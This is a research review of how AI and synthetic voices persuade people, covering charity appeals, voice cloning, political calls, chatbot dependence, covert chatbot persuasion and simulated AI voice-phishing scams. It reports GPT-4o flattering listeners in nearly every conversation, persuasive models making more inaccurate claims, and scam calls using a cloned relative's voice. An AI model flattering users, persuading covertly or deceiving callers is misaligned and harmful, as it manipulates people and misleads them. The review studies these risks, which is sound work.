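Other studies of sales voices also found that tone matters, but that its effects vary. Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the tone, apparent age and gender of a shopping assistant's voice, and found that positive or neutral tones were more persuasive. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran a field experiment on persuasion by voice chatbots. The voice's effects differed by the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city, and whether it was a weekday or the weekend.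 A company could use these differences to match voices to customers. But when researchers divide customers in this many ways, some differences will appear by chance, so it would be good to see the same pattern in a second set of customers.

### A trembling voice and real clicks

None of the human-speaker experiments in the previous section varied fear or sadness. *Designing Vulnerable Conversational AI* (Efthymiou and Hildebrand, 2022) studied a trembling synthetic voice, which is close to both.

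The fuller version of this work includes three studies of a charity appeal. Listeners thought the trembling agent was more psychologically vulnerable, felt more empathic concern, and were more willing to donate. The proposed mechanism is that a trembling voice makes people feel sorry for the speaker, which differs from Van Zant and Berger's suggestion that a confident voice changes what people think the speaker believes.

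Willingness to donate is only a stated intention, but the researchers also ran a large field experiment with online charity adverts. The trembling voice increased the share of people who clicked and reduced the adverts' cost per showing. The experiment measured real behaviour outside a laboratory, which is rare in this literature. However, clicking doesn't commit anyone to donating, and some people close the page when it asks for their card number. Advertising systems can also show different versions of an advert to different kinds of people, so a field test like this is only as reliable as its control over who sees each version.

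Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that a machine's emotional tone can affect what people do. It comes from charity appeals, where listeners may be ready to feel sympathy. The same trembling voice might have no effect in a call from a phone company, or a larger effect in a call from someone claiming to be a relative in trouble.

### When listeners think the voice is artificial

If people know that a voice is synthetic, they might discount the emotion in it. *When Machines Speak with Feeling* (Fan and Liu, 2025) tested this by changing what listeners believed about the source of the voice.

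An initial test checked whether listeners could recognize emotion in synthetic speech. Thirty-eight listeners at a Chinese university heard Mandarin sentences with neutral content, such as one about a package arriving today, spoken with different emotions by people and by a text-to-speech system called Seed-TTS. They identified the emotion correctly in 79.8% of human clips and 72.7% of synthetic ones. Fear was the hardest to identify, at 69.5% and 61.1% respectively. Listeners also rated the human voices as more natural, at about 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with about 4.0 for the synthetic voices. Speech with small irregularities in pitch and loudness tended to get higher naturalness ratings, so a voice can apparently sound artificial if it is too regular.

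In the second study, the researchers told 26 people that all the clips were human and 27 people that all of them were AI. Both groups heard a mixture of human and AI clips. The clips accompanied short scenarios, such as a request for a donation or a piece of personal advice.

People who believed the speaker was human rated it 1.16 points higher for trust on a seven-point scale and 1.25 points higher for empathy. The effect on trust was 1.37 standard deviations for angry speech, 0.73 for sad speech and 0.57 for happy speech. The "human" group also said they would be more likely to donate or follow the advice, though no actual donations were involved.

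The groups were so small that the exact effect sizes are unreliable, and telling people beforehand that they will hear an AI encourages them to judge it as one. The emotions were also paired with different scenarios (the donation request was either neutral or angry, for example), which makes them hard to compare. Still, listeners do seem to trust a voice less when they think a machine produced it, which partly answers the question that Van Zant and Berger's work left open.

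This is compatible with the trembling-voice result, because an "AI" label could make people less generous overall while a trembling AI still raises more than a steady one. The drop in generosity also depends on the listener knowing that the voice is an AI, so an AI that passes for a person on the phone would avoid it.

### Voices that resemble the listener's own

A system that has heard someone speak could reply in a voice similar to theirs. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, studied whether this would make the system more persuasive. Her paper, "Vocal similarity, timbre and persuasion in consumer-spokesperson interactions", appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research*.

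Hyun's research concerns timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices even when they have the same pitch and loudness. Software measures timbre by cutting a recording into short slices, calculating how much of each slice's sound energy lies at low and high frequencies, and reducing the result to a set of numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. Two voices are similar in timbre if their coefficients are close together.

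According to the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026), the research began with more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television programme where entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Entrepreneurs who sounded more like an investor did better. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where the researchers had no recordings of the backers, campaigns did better when the speaker's voice was closer to the average human voice.

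These data come from people spending real money, but the entrepreneurs differed in more than their voices. An entrepreneur who sounds similar to an investor may also come from the same region or social class, or propose the sort of business that the investor understands. Hyun controlled for gender and pitch, which deals with only part of this problem.

The experiments are better evidence about cause. Hyun's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?*, contains an earlier version of the work and describes five laboratory studies with both human and AI-generated voices. The university's account of the published paper mentions four. People trusted a recommender more when its voice resembled theirs, and this made them more likely to accept the recommendation.

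Similarity helps most when listeners have little other information. On Kickstarter, it mattered less for campaigns that the site's staff had endorsed. In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun made the same point about celebrities, whom listeners can judge by what they already know. This pattern fits the elaboration likelihood model's idea of a peripheral cue.

A voice that is too similar to the listener's own might have the opposite effect. Many people cringe at recordings of themselves, and Hyun told Nautilus that a very close match could seem creepy, especially if customers learned that companies were doing it deliberately. The experiments did not test this prediction, because their AI voices resembled the participants' voices without matching them exactly.

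In *Digital Lyrebirds: Experimental Evidence That Voice-Based Deep Fakes Influence Trust*, Scott Schanke, Gordon Burtch and Gautam Ray report an online experiment on actual voice clones and consumer trust. A review on the legal site Jotwell explains the idea through similarity attraction, the tendency to like people who seem similar to oneself. If clones do increase trust, the creepy zone may be smaller than Hyun expects, or people may not notice that they are in it.

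Hyun has also connected the findings to scammers who imitate a victim's relatives. These scammers benefit from the victim's mistaken belief about who is calling, whereas a stranger whose timbre happens to be close to the listener's benefits from a faint sense of familiarity. The mistaken belief could be powerful even if the familiarity had no effect.

### Male and female callers

In the largest of these experiments, AI agents talked by phone with about 4,300 American adults and tried to change their minds about politics. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, ran the experiment with colleagues there and at Purdue University. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) reports on the version published in the journal *PNAS*.

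The researchers wanted to explain why women appear, on average, to be less politically persuasive than men, though the evidence for this is mixed. Listeners may react to the sound of a woman's voice, or men and women may argue differently, for example in how tentatively they phrase things. These explanations are almost impossible to separate with human speakers, because even trained actors find it hard to keep their speech habits constant throughout a live conversation. With an AI agent, researchers can use the same prompt every time and change only the voice.

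The participants, who joined in May and June 2025, first answered the same three questions about government spending on national defence and on aid to the poor. The questions were whether the spending did more harm or good, whether it should go up or down, and whether it strengthened democracy. The researchers combined the answers on each topic into one attitude score. They then randomly assigned each person a topic and a male-sounding or female-sounding caller, balancing the groups by gender and party. Americans tend to see defence as a masculine issue and aid to the poor as a feminine one.

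The caller's gender made no meaningful difference to its persuasiveness. Women who took the calls were more open to changing their minds than men, and people changed their views more on defence than on aid. The outcome was an attitude rating, but a live phone conversation about a real issue is far closer to ordinary life than a recorded advert.

This null result is informative because the sample was large. If about 2,150 people heard each voice, the margin of error on the difference between the voices would be roughly ±0.06 SD. Van Zant and Berger found an effect of 0.21 SD for persuasive delivery, and an advantage that large for male voices would almost certainly have shown up here.

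Female-sounding voices may be an exception. The laboratory's abstract, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports "important penalties" when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and no such penalties for male-sounding voices. This fits role congruity theory, which holds that listeners give a speaker less authority when the topic or position clashes with what they expect from that speaker's gender. But this finding is less certain than the overall result because it comes from only a fraction of the calls. If it holds up, a campaign could avoid the penalty by giving the female voice only the positions that people expect from women. This would be distasteful, but it would not be difficult to automate.

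The experiment therefore tested one feature of vocal identity, the caller's gender, which doesn't seem to matter much on average. It is weak evidence about affective voice control because it didn't vary how frightened, confident or warm the caller sounded. It also can't settle whether speech is more persuasive than text, since everyone got a phone call.

### Four weeks with a talking chatbot

All of the studies so far measured responses to a recording or a short encounter. But people use voice assistants for months, and an expressive voice might affect them mainly by making them come back.

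*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked each person to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to ordinary text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation: a personal topic each day, an impersonal topic, or anything the user liked.

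After four weeks, the researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Dependence included distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, and problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use. The table shows the differences from text, adjusted for people's initial scores and daily time with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
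|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All six differences are statistically significant and favour voice, but they are tiny. Among people who were already fairly dependent early in the study, those who used the engaging voice also ended up less dependent than those who used text. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a warm, expressive voice made people dependent.

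Across the conditions, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The advantages of voice shrank with longer use, and with the neutral voice they partly reversed: heavy users socialized less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but users chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

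#### The problem with adjusting for time

The adjustment for daily use makes the table harder to interpret. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If an expressive voice increases dependence by keeping people talking, comparing people who talked for equal amounts of time removes this effect.

Each extra minute of daily use was associated with about 0.10 more points of dependence. The engaging voice added 1.81 minutes compared with text, which corresponds to about 0.18 points, more than the 0.11-point benefit in the table. The engaging voice may therefore have increased dependence, but this rough calculation doesn't show that it did, because the link with time is only a correlation and could run in the other direction.

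#### What else changed along with the voice

The prompts that created the two voices changed the words as well as the tone. By the researchers' automated count, the chatbot gave empathetic responses in about 43% of messages with the engaging voice, 29% with the neutral voice and 47% in text. People also revealed more about themselves in text, perhaps because typing is more private than talking. So no difference between the three versions of ChatGPT in the trial can be attributed to delivery alone.

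Text may also be a better medium for some kinds of comfort. The preprint *The empathic voice penalty* reports that an empathetic message seems less empathetic when spoken aloud, whether by a human or an AI. Inzlicht (2026), in *Voice Can Help and Hurt AI Empathy*, treats the effect as depending on context.

One comparison in the trial did isolate a feature of the voice, its gender. The researchers randomly assigned each voice user either Ember, which sounds male, or Sol, which sounds female. People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier (by 0.17 points) and more dependent (by 0.16) than the others. These differences are larger than any in the table. But they come from an exploratory analysis of many characteristics, with only two voices, and the researchers say that establishing cause would take further controlled experiments.

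### From dependence to influence

Dependence could make a chatbot more influential in several ways. Most simply, someone who talks to an assistant every day gives it more chances to recommend things. A dependent user may also be reluctant to disagree with it or switch to another, and may have told it a great deal that it could use in an argument. Anna Gausen of the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a version of this last possibility in a talk on the institute's research, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025). One of her examples of combined influence is an AI that uses its rapport with a user, or what it has learned through the relationship, to persuade them more effectively.

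A pleasant voice might also make people less wary more directly. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes research in which humanlike voice qualities made assistants more enjoyable, and greater enjoyment was associated with lower perceived security risk and less intention to stop using them.

But the chatbots in Fang and colleagues' study did not try to sell participants anything or change their opinions, and the researchers did not measure whether dependent users took the chatbot's advice more often. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. However, the researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence may have led to trust, or a general fondness for the chatbot may have led to both.

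A later trial, which Gausen presented in December 2025, studied attachment more closely. For a month, 3,500 people talked to AI systems that varied in how "relationship-seeking" they were, meaning how much they encouraged users to treat them as a social partner. The researchers adjusted this trait with steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. People came to want the AI's company more while enjoying it less. Emotional conversations lifted their mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit.

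People became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking systems, not the most extreme ones. Similarly, in the Mandarin study, a normal emotional voice often worked better than an exaggerated one, though that study measured reactions to short clips rather than attachment over a month. The attachment trial varied how much the AI sought a relationship rather than how it sounded, so it also leaves the effect of the voice unknown. To measure that effect, researchers would need to have an assistant speak the same words to people in either a warm or a flat voice for several weeks, then recommend something that costs them money, and count how many accept.

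## Political persuasion trials in speech and in text

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics, and nearly all of them use typed conversations. A few have used speech, but none varied the AI's emotion or manner while keeping its words the same. The text trials are still relevant to voice because they show fairly clearly what makes a chatbot persuasive, including how fast it can convey information.

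### OpenAI's voice test of GPT-4o

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an early test of spoken persuasion that is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, was in both text and voice. At the time, persuasion was one of four categories of severe risk in OpenAI's safety framework, but the company later removed it.

More than 3,800 people took part in the voice test. They all lived in US states with safe Senate races, where three election forecasters agreed on the likely winner, presumably so that the experiment couldn't affect a close result. Participants either listened to a recorded clip or had a live conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. OpenAI then measured how far their hypothetical party preferences had moved.

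The AI clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, and the AI conversations were 65% as effective as the human conversations. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show that clips worked better than conversations. If a human clip moved people by 2 points and a human conversation by 6, the AI clip would move them by about 1.6 points and the AI conversation by 3.9.

Little of the persuasive effect remained after a week. OpenAI reported effects of 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. It then played participants clips arguing for the other side to minimize any lasting influence.

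Using thresholds it had registered in advance, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and just above the threshold for medium for text. The two tests were too different to show whether GPT-4o was less persuasive in speech than in text. In the text test, people read AI-written articles or chatted with the model about particular political topics, and OpenAI compared the effects with those of articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons, which was enough for the medium rating. The voice test measured party preferences, which are probably harder to shift than the opinions on issues measured in the text test, and it used a different human comparison.

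The voice test also can't isolate the effect of delivery, because GPT-4o and the human speakers differed in their arguments and phrasing as well as their voices, and OpenAI didn't compare one tone of voice with another. The people OpenAI had recruited to look for flaws in the model had worried that false information might be more persuasive in audio, especially if someone told the model to speak emotively or emphatically. OpenAI responded by pointing to the persuasion test, but testing that worry would have required comparing the same script in a flat voice and an emphatic one.

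### Information beats psychological tactics

The text trials have since become much larger. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that was usually trying to change their mind. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

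Persuasive conversations moved people by roughly 10 points compared with a control group, depending on the model. The effect was 8.6 points for a text version of GPT-4o from August 2024, the month of OpenAI's system card, and 11.8 points for a version from March 2025. Conversations were also more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. This effect was much more durable than the one in OpenAI's voice test, but the two studies measured different outcomes, which could easily explain the difference.

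The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points, while those instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some well-known psychological techniques did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judgment. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

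Hackenburg and colleagues explain these differences by information density, the number of factual claims a model makes in a conversation. Across the strategies they compared, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among models that had gone through a commercial developer's own training.

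The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But lying doesn't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

In a separate set of election experiments covered by Scientific American, chatbots that didn't back up their arguments with evidence were also less persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign adverts. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

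These trials don't show that emotional delivery would have little effect, because the models had to attempt storytelling and sympathetic listening, the techniques a warm voice would be most likely to help, in plain text. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that these techniques may fail because people find an AI less empathic than a human, not because the techniques are weak in general. Adding a voice could make an AI seem more empathic or less.

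### When the opponents were experts

If persuasion comes from claims, an AI should out-persuade even very good humans, because it can produce claims almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

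The table shows how far each group moved people on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

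Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their scores rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies was more successful at closing the gap. In the first study, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second study, some participants talked to an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted version.

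The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of its argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. So the AI lost persuasiveness mainly by saying less, even though it seemed more human than before.

However, I'm not sure the number of claims is the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies they ended up making about five. They then tied with an AI that made 12. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they did something useful that a count of claims doesn't measure.

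#### Donations and fading effects

In another experiment, the AI and the professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence. People gave up real money, but the amounts were very small.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation appeal had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

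### How much an AI can say in ten minutes

These expert trials used no speech, so applying their results to voice takes some inference. If the AI's lead comes from delivering more information, speech should shrink it, because an AI can't talk much faster than a person and still be easy to follow.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. The calls averaged 10.37 minutes and 1,310 words, or about 126 words a minute for both speakers combined. If the AI did between half and two-thirds of the talking, it would say roughly 630 to 840 words in ten minutes.

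In the typed conversations with the unrestricted AI, replies averaged 294 words. A typical conversation in that research had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes, so the AI would have written about 1,760 words, or 1,260 in ten minutes, including the time people spent reading and typing. The actual rate was probably a little higher, because the 14 minutes also reflects conversations with human persuaders, who were slower.

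| Ten minutes with | Words from the AI |
|---|---|
| An unrestricted AI, typed | about 1,260 |
| An AI on a call | about 630–840 |
| An AI held to human typing speed | at most 360 |

The AI therefore says between half and two-thirds as many words in the call as it writes in the chat. That is still far more than the restricted AI could type, so an AI would probably lose less by speaking than the tie with the coached debaters suggests.

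The limit on word count comes more from the conversation than from the voice's speed. In Rabin and colleagues' tests, Google's Charon voice read at 131 to 191 words a minute. Ten minutes of uninterrupted speech at those speeds would contain at least as many words as the typed chat. But a single 294-word reply would take about two minutes at the slower speed, and most people would interrupt well before the end. Frantzi and colleagues kept GPT-4o's replies to 125 tokens, somewhat under 100 words.

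People also use words differently when they talk. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI, and found that spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than typed ones. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people gave an AI interviewer much longer answers by voice than by text. If the same happens in a persuasive call, the listener takes up more of the time, and each minute of the AI's speech may contain fewer separate claims. (On the other hand, a talkative listener gives the AI more to work with.)

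#### Human persuaders speed up

Speech would also let the human debaters respond faster. The elite debaters typed about 34 words a minute while composing their replies. Even the modest speaking pace in the feminism calls is nearly four times as fast, and competitive debaters tend to speak quickly. In a spoken contest, the AI would have to slow down while its human opponents sped up, and both changes should narrow the gap.

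This fits OpenAI's voice test, where humans did better than GPT-4o, but only loosely, because GPT-4o was an older model and the test measured party preference. Still, AI beating champion debaters in text is no reason to expect the same margin on the phone.

#### Could delivery make up the difference?

We can estimate roughly how much less persuasive an AI would be in speech because it says fewer words. In the expert trials, going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. On that scale, halving the number of claims would reduce persuasion by about 2.6 points, and cutting the number by a third would reduce it by about 1.5. An AI that moved people by 13 or 14 points in text would then move them by about 11 or 12 in speech, not counting any effect of the voice itself.

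A small gain from delivery would offset the 2.6-point loss, which is about 0.1 standard deviations (SD) if people's ratings have an SD of 25 points. Van Zant and Berger's amateur speakers gained 0.21 SD by reading the same words persuasively instead of normally.

This comparison deserves little weight, though, because people usually care more about politics than about televisions. The estimate also assumes that a spoken claim is as persuasive as a written one. Listeners can't go back to check a doubtful statistic, which might help the speaker, but they also can't revisit a good argument. And comparing a persuasive reading with an ordinary one doesn't measure what an ordinary voice adds to plain text.

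The argument from speaking speed also applies more to persuasion than to compliance. Hackenburg and colleagues point to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which measured actions as well as attitudes. In its experiments, the effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. A caller who wants a signature or a payment may not need to make 37 factual claims, so slow speech would be less of a handicap and an urgent tone might be more of an advantage.

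### Direct comparisons of voice and text

The obvious way to find out whether AI is more persuasive in speech or in text is to have the same AI try to persuade one group by voice and another by text. Frantzi and colleagues describe evidence from such comparisons as sparse, and it was still sparse in late 2026.

The closest study to a political persuasion trial in both speech and text is Moore, Goodman and colleagues' *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026). GPT-5 argued with people over four rounds about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Thirty-two people had the conversation in text and another 24 had it in audio, with each clip limited to 30 seconds. GPT-5 was persuasive in both formats, compared with conversations about unrelated topics.

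This shows that GPT-5 can also persuade people in audio, but it gives little evidence about which format is more persuasive. With groups of 24 and 32, the margin of error on their difference is about half a standard deviation in either direction, so even a fairly large advantage for voice could go undetected. The audio group also saw a transcript as they talked, so they could read every claim, which removes much of the disadvantage that speech might otherwise have.

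Moore and colleagues also used a language model to score GPT-5's written messages for logic, emotional appeal and appeals to authority. Emotional appeal had no clear relationship with how much people changed their views in the main text group or in an earlier set of 750 debates. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion in both. The scores are based only on the words, so they don't measure the effect of emotion conveyed by voice.

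#### A spoken trial about feminism

A recent trial by Frantzi and colleagues tested political persuasion by voice but had no text group. They randomly assigned 616 people to four conditions. GPT-4o maintained in one that feminism had gone too far and in another that it had not gone far enough. In the third it had no assigned position, and in the fourth people only recorded their own views. The researchers never told the model to persuade anyone.

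The model still moved people's opinions toward whichever position it was assigned, and the effect was larger for the pro-feminist position. Talking to the version with no assigned position also made people more favourable to feminism, which suggests that the model's responses leaned pro-feminist by default.

GPT-4o flattered or avoided challenging its listeners in nearly every conversation. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how much they changed their minds, which is weak evidence against the idea that an agreeable manner is persuasive in itself. However, the researchers judged flattery from transcripts and didn't vary the voice, which came from a separate text-to-speech model, so a warm tone might have a different effect from warm words.

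Other voice experiments don't compare political persuasion in speech and in text. The phone experiment in *The Sound of Persuasion* had no text group, and the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues wasn't about politics. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports further results from that trial, but they concern people's preferences for emotional support from an AI.

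Research on human communicators gives some reason to expect only a small difference between speech and text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a large study that found political videos only slightly more persuasive than text, and another in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening in video conversations added nothing to persuasion. If seeing and hearing a person adds only a little, a synthetic voice alone may not add much more. But a speech model, unlike the usual recorded video, can adjust its manner to each listener, and that ability remains untested in politics.

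### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In all the trials above, people had agreed to have a conversation, usually for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people have no particular reason to talk about the subject.

Researchers built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the first group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation at the end in which an AI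 openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The covert campaign shifted about 1% of people on support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the open conversation shifted 21%.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. They estimate that reaching the same share of people without those additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

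Lack of exposure doesn't explain everything. Even among people whom the covert instructions did reach, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD. People whose usual conversations offered more openings encountered more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. Passing remarks may be too brief to persuade. A typical covert conversation included about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

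Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that told its chatbot to persuade more forcefully would presumably lose more users.

A determined company might do better than this, since the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and didn't train the models specifically to persuade. But they also picked an issue on which opinions should be fairly easy to change, so a covert campaign about abortion or a presidential election might do even worse.

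#### What this means for laboratory results

A laboratory trial measures the effect of a conversation on people who have it. To predict influence in ordinary life, we also need to know how often such conversations happen and whether people stay in them. The 0.36 SD and 0.034 SD effects come from the same population and the same issue, so the gap between them is a good reason not to treat the larger one as a forecast.

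The same caution applies to experiments on voice. A paid participant will probably listen to a flat recording to the end, while someone at home can hang up. So laboratory studies could underestimate how persuasive an expressive voice is, if its main benefit is to keep people listening. People talked longer each day with ChatGPT's engaging voice and clicked more on the charity adverts with a trembling voice, which hints that expressive voices hold attention. But neither result involved politics, and the covert experiment shows that extra exposure doesn't guarantee extra persuasion. The chatbot in that experiment had a hands-free voice mode, but the researchers didn't compare it with text.

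A phone caller also picks the subject and can start arguing in the first sentence, whereas a chatbot generally has to wait for its user to bring the subject up. An AI that phones voters is therefore closer to the open conversation than to the covert one, provided that people answer and don't hang up. Perhaps few would, but a campaign that rang a million people and kept 2% of them on the line would still have 20,000 conversations. We can't tell from the trials so far whether a better voice would raise that 2% to 4%.

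## Simulated scam calls

Because researchers can't defraud people to find out which scam calls work, most play recordings to volunteers and ask what they would have done.

The largest experiment of this kind comes from Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They randomly assigned 4,100 American adults to 37 conditions, and each person judged one call, either as a recording or as a written transcript. The AI voices came from six systems: Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. Recordings of human callers provided a baseline. Some calls were harmless, and the rest used one of five scams:

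- a problem with a MasterCard account;
- a problem with a Gmail account;
- a request for a donation;
- a story about the police and a grandmother;
- a sister in distress, whose voice was an ElevenLabs clone.

People rated the caller's sentiment, persuasiveness, trustworthiness and human-likeness on five-point scales and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The researchers also interviewed 12 people at length about their reasoning.

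### How many people would comply

Across the five AI-voiced scams, 16.5% of people answered "yes" or "unsure". The cloned sister did best, at 36.1%.

Both figures include people who answered "unsure", so they are upper limits on the share who said they would comply. Some of those people would soon have hung up, while others are the people a persistent caller would keep pressing. Even a "yes" is only a stated intention, since nobody handed over any money.

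Heiding and colleagues compare the scams by their odds, meaning the number of people who would or might comply divided by the number who wouldn't. The odds for the cloned sister were 0.361 ÷ 0.639, or about 0.57, which was 5.33 times the odds for the MasterCard call. The MasterCard odds were therefore about 0.11, which means just under 10% of people would or might comply. The same calculation gives rough percentages for the other scams.

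| Scam | Odds relative to MasterCard | Share who would or might comply |
|---|---|---|
| MasterCard | 1 | about 10% |
| Gmail | no significant difference | – |
| Donation | about 3 | about 24% |
| Police and grandmother | 3.1 | about 25% |
| Cloned sister | 5.33 | 36.1% |

The MasterCard, Gmail and donation scams all used the same five AI voices, so the voices can't explain why the donation request did so much better than the other two. Most of that gap must come from the stories the callers told. This is perhaps the cleanest comparison in the experiment.

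### The sister's voice and the sister's story

The 36.1% figure does not isolate the effect of the cloned voice, because the sister call differed from the MasterCard call in at least three ways: it used a clone, it told an emotional story, and the caller claimed to be family. Any one of these could have produced most of the difference. To separate them, researchers would need to have an ordinary synthetic voice read the sister's script and the clone read the MasterCard script.

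The clone also imitated somebody the listeners had never met. The researchers prepared the recordings in advance and assigned them at random, so listeners had to imagine that the voice was their sister's and could not recognize whom it resembled. We can conclude from the result that an emotional family story in a realistic voice gets many people to consider helping, but we can infer very little about how a parent would respond to a call in their own daughter's voice.

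When a human stranger asked for a donation in a recorded call, 32.6% of people would or might have complied, only 3.5 points fewer than for the cloned sister. If the 37 groups were of equal size, each had about 111 people, and the margin of error on the difference between any two groups is around 12 points. The stranger may therefore have done just as well as the supposed sister.

That 32.6% is also higher than the figure of about 24% for the donation scam as a whole, which would fit the idea that a better voice helps, but the gap is about as large as the margin of error on the human figure alone.

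#### Hearing the call and reading it

Comparing recordings with transcripts comes closest to isolating delivery, because a transcript keeps the words and removes the voice. Both listeners and readers rated scam calls lower than harmless ones on all four scales. They were put off mainly by the request, not by something odd in the synthetic voice.

However, this finding is about suspicion, and it doesn't show whether people who hear a frightened caller are more willing to pay than people who read the same plea. Even a clear answer to that question would only show the effect of having a voice at all, because the experiment compared voice systems, not tones of voice. One system might have sounded warmer or more urgent than another, but it would also have differed in many other ways.

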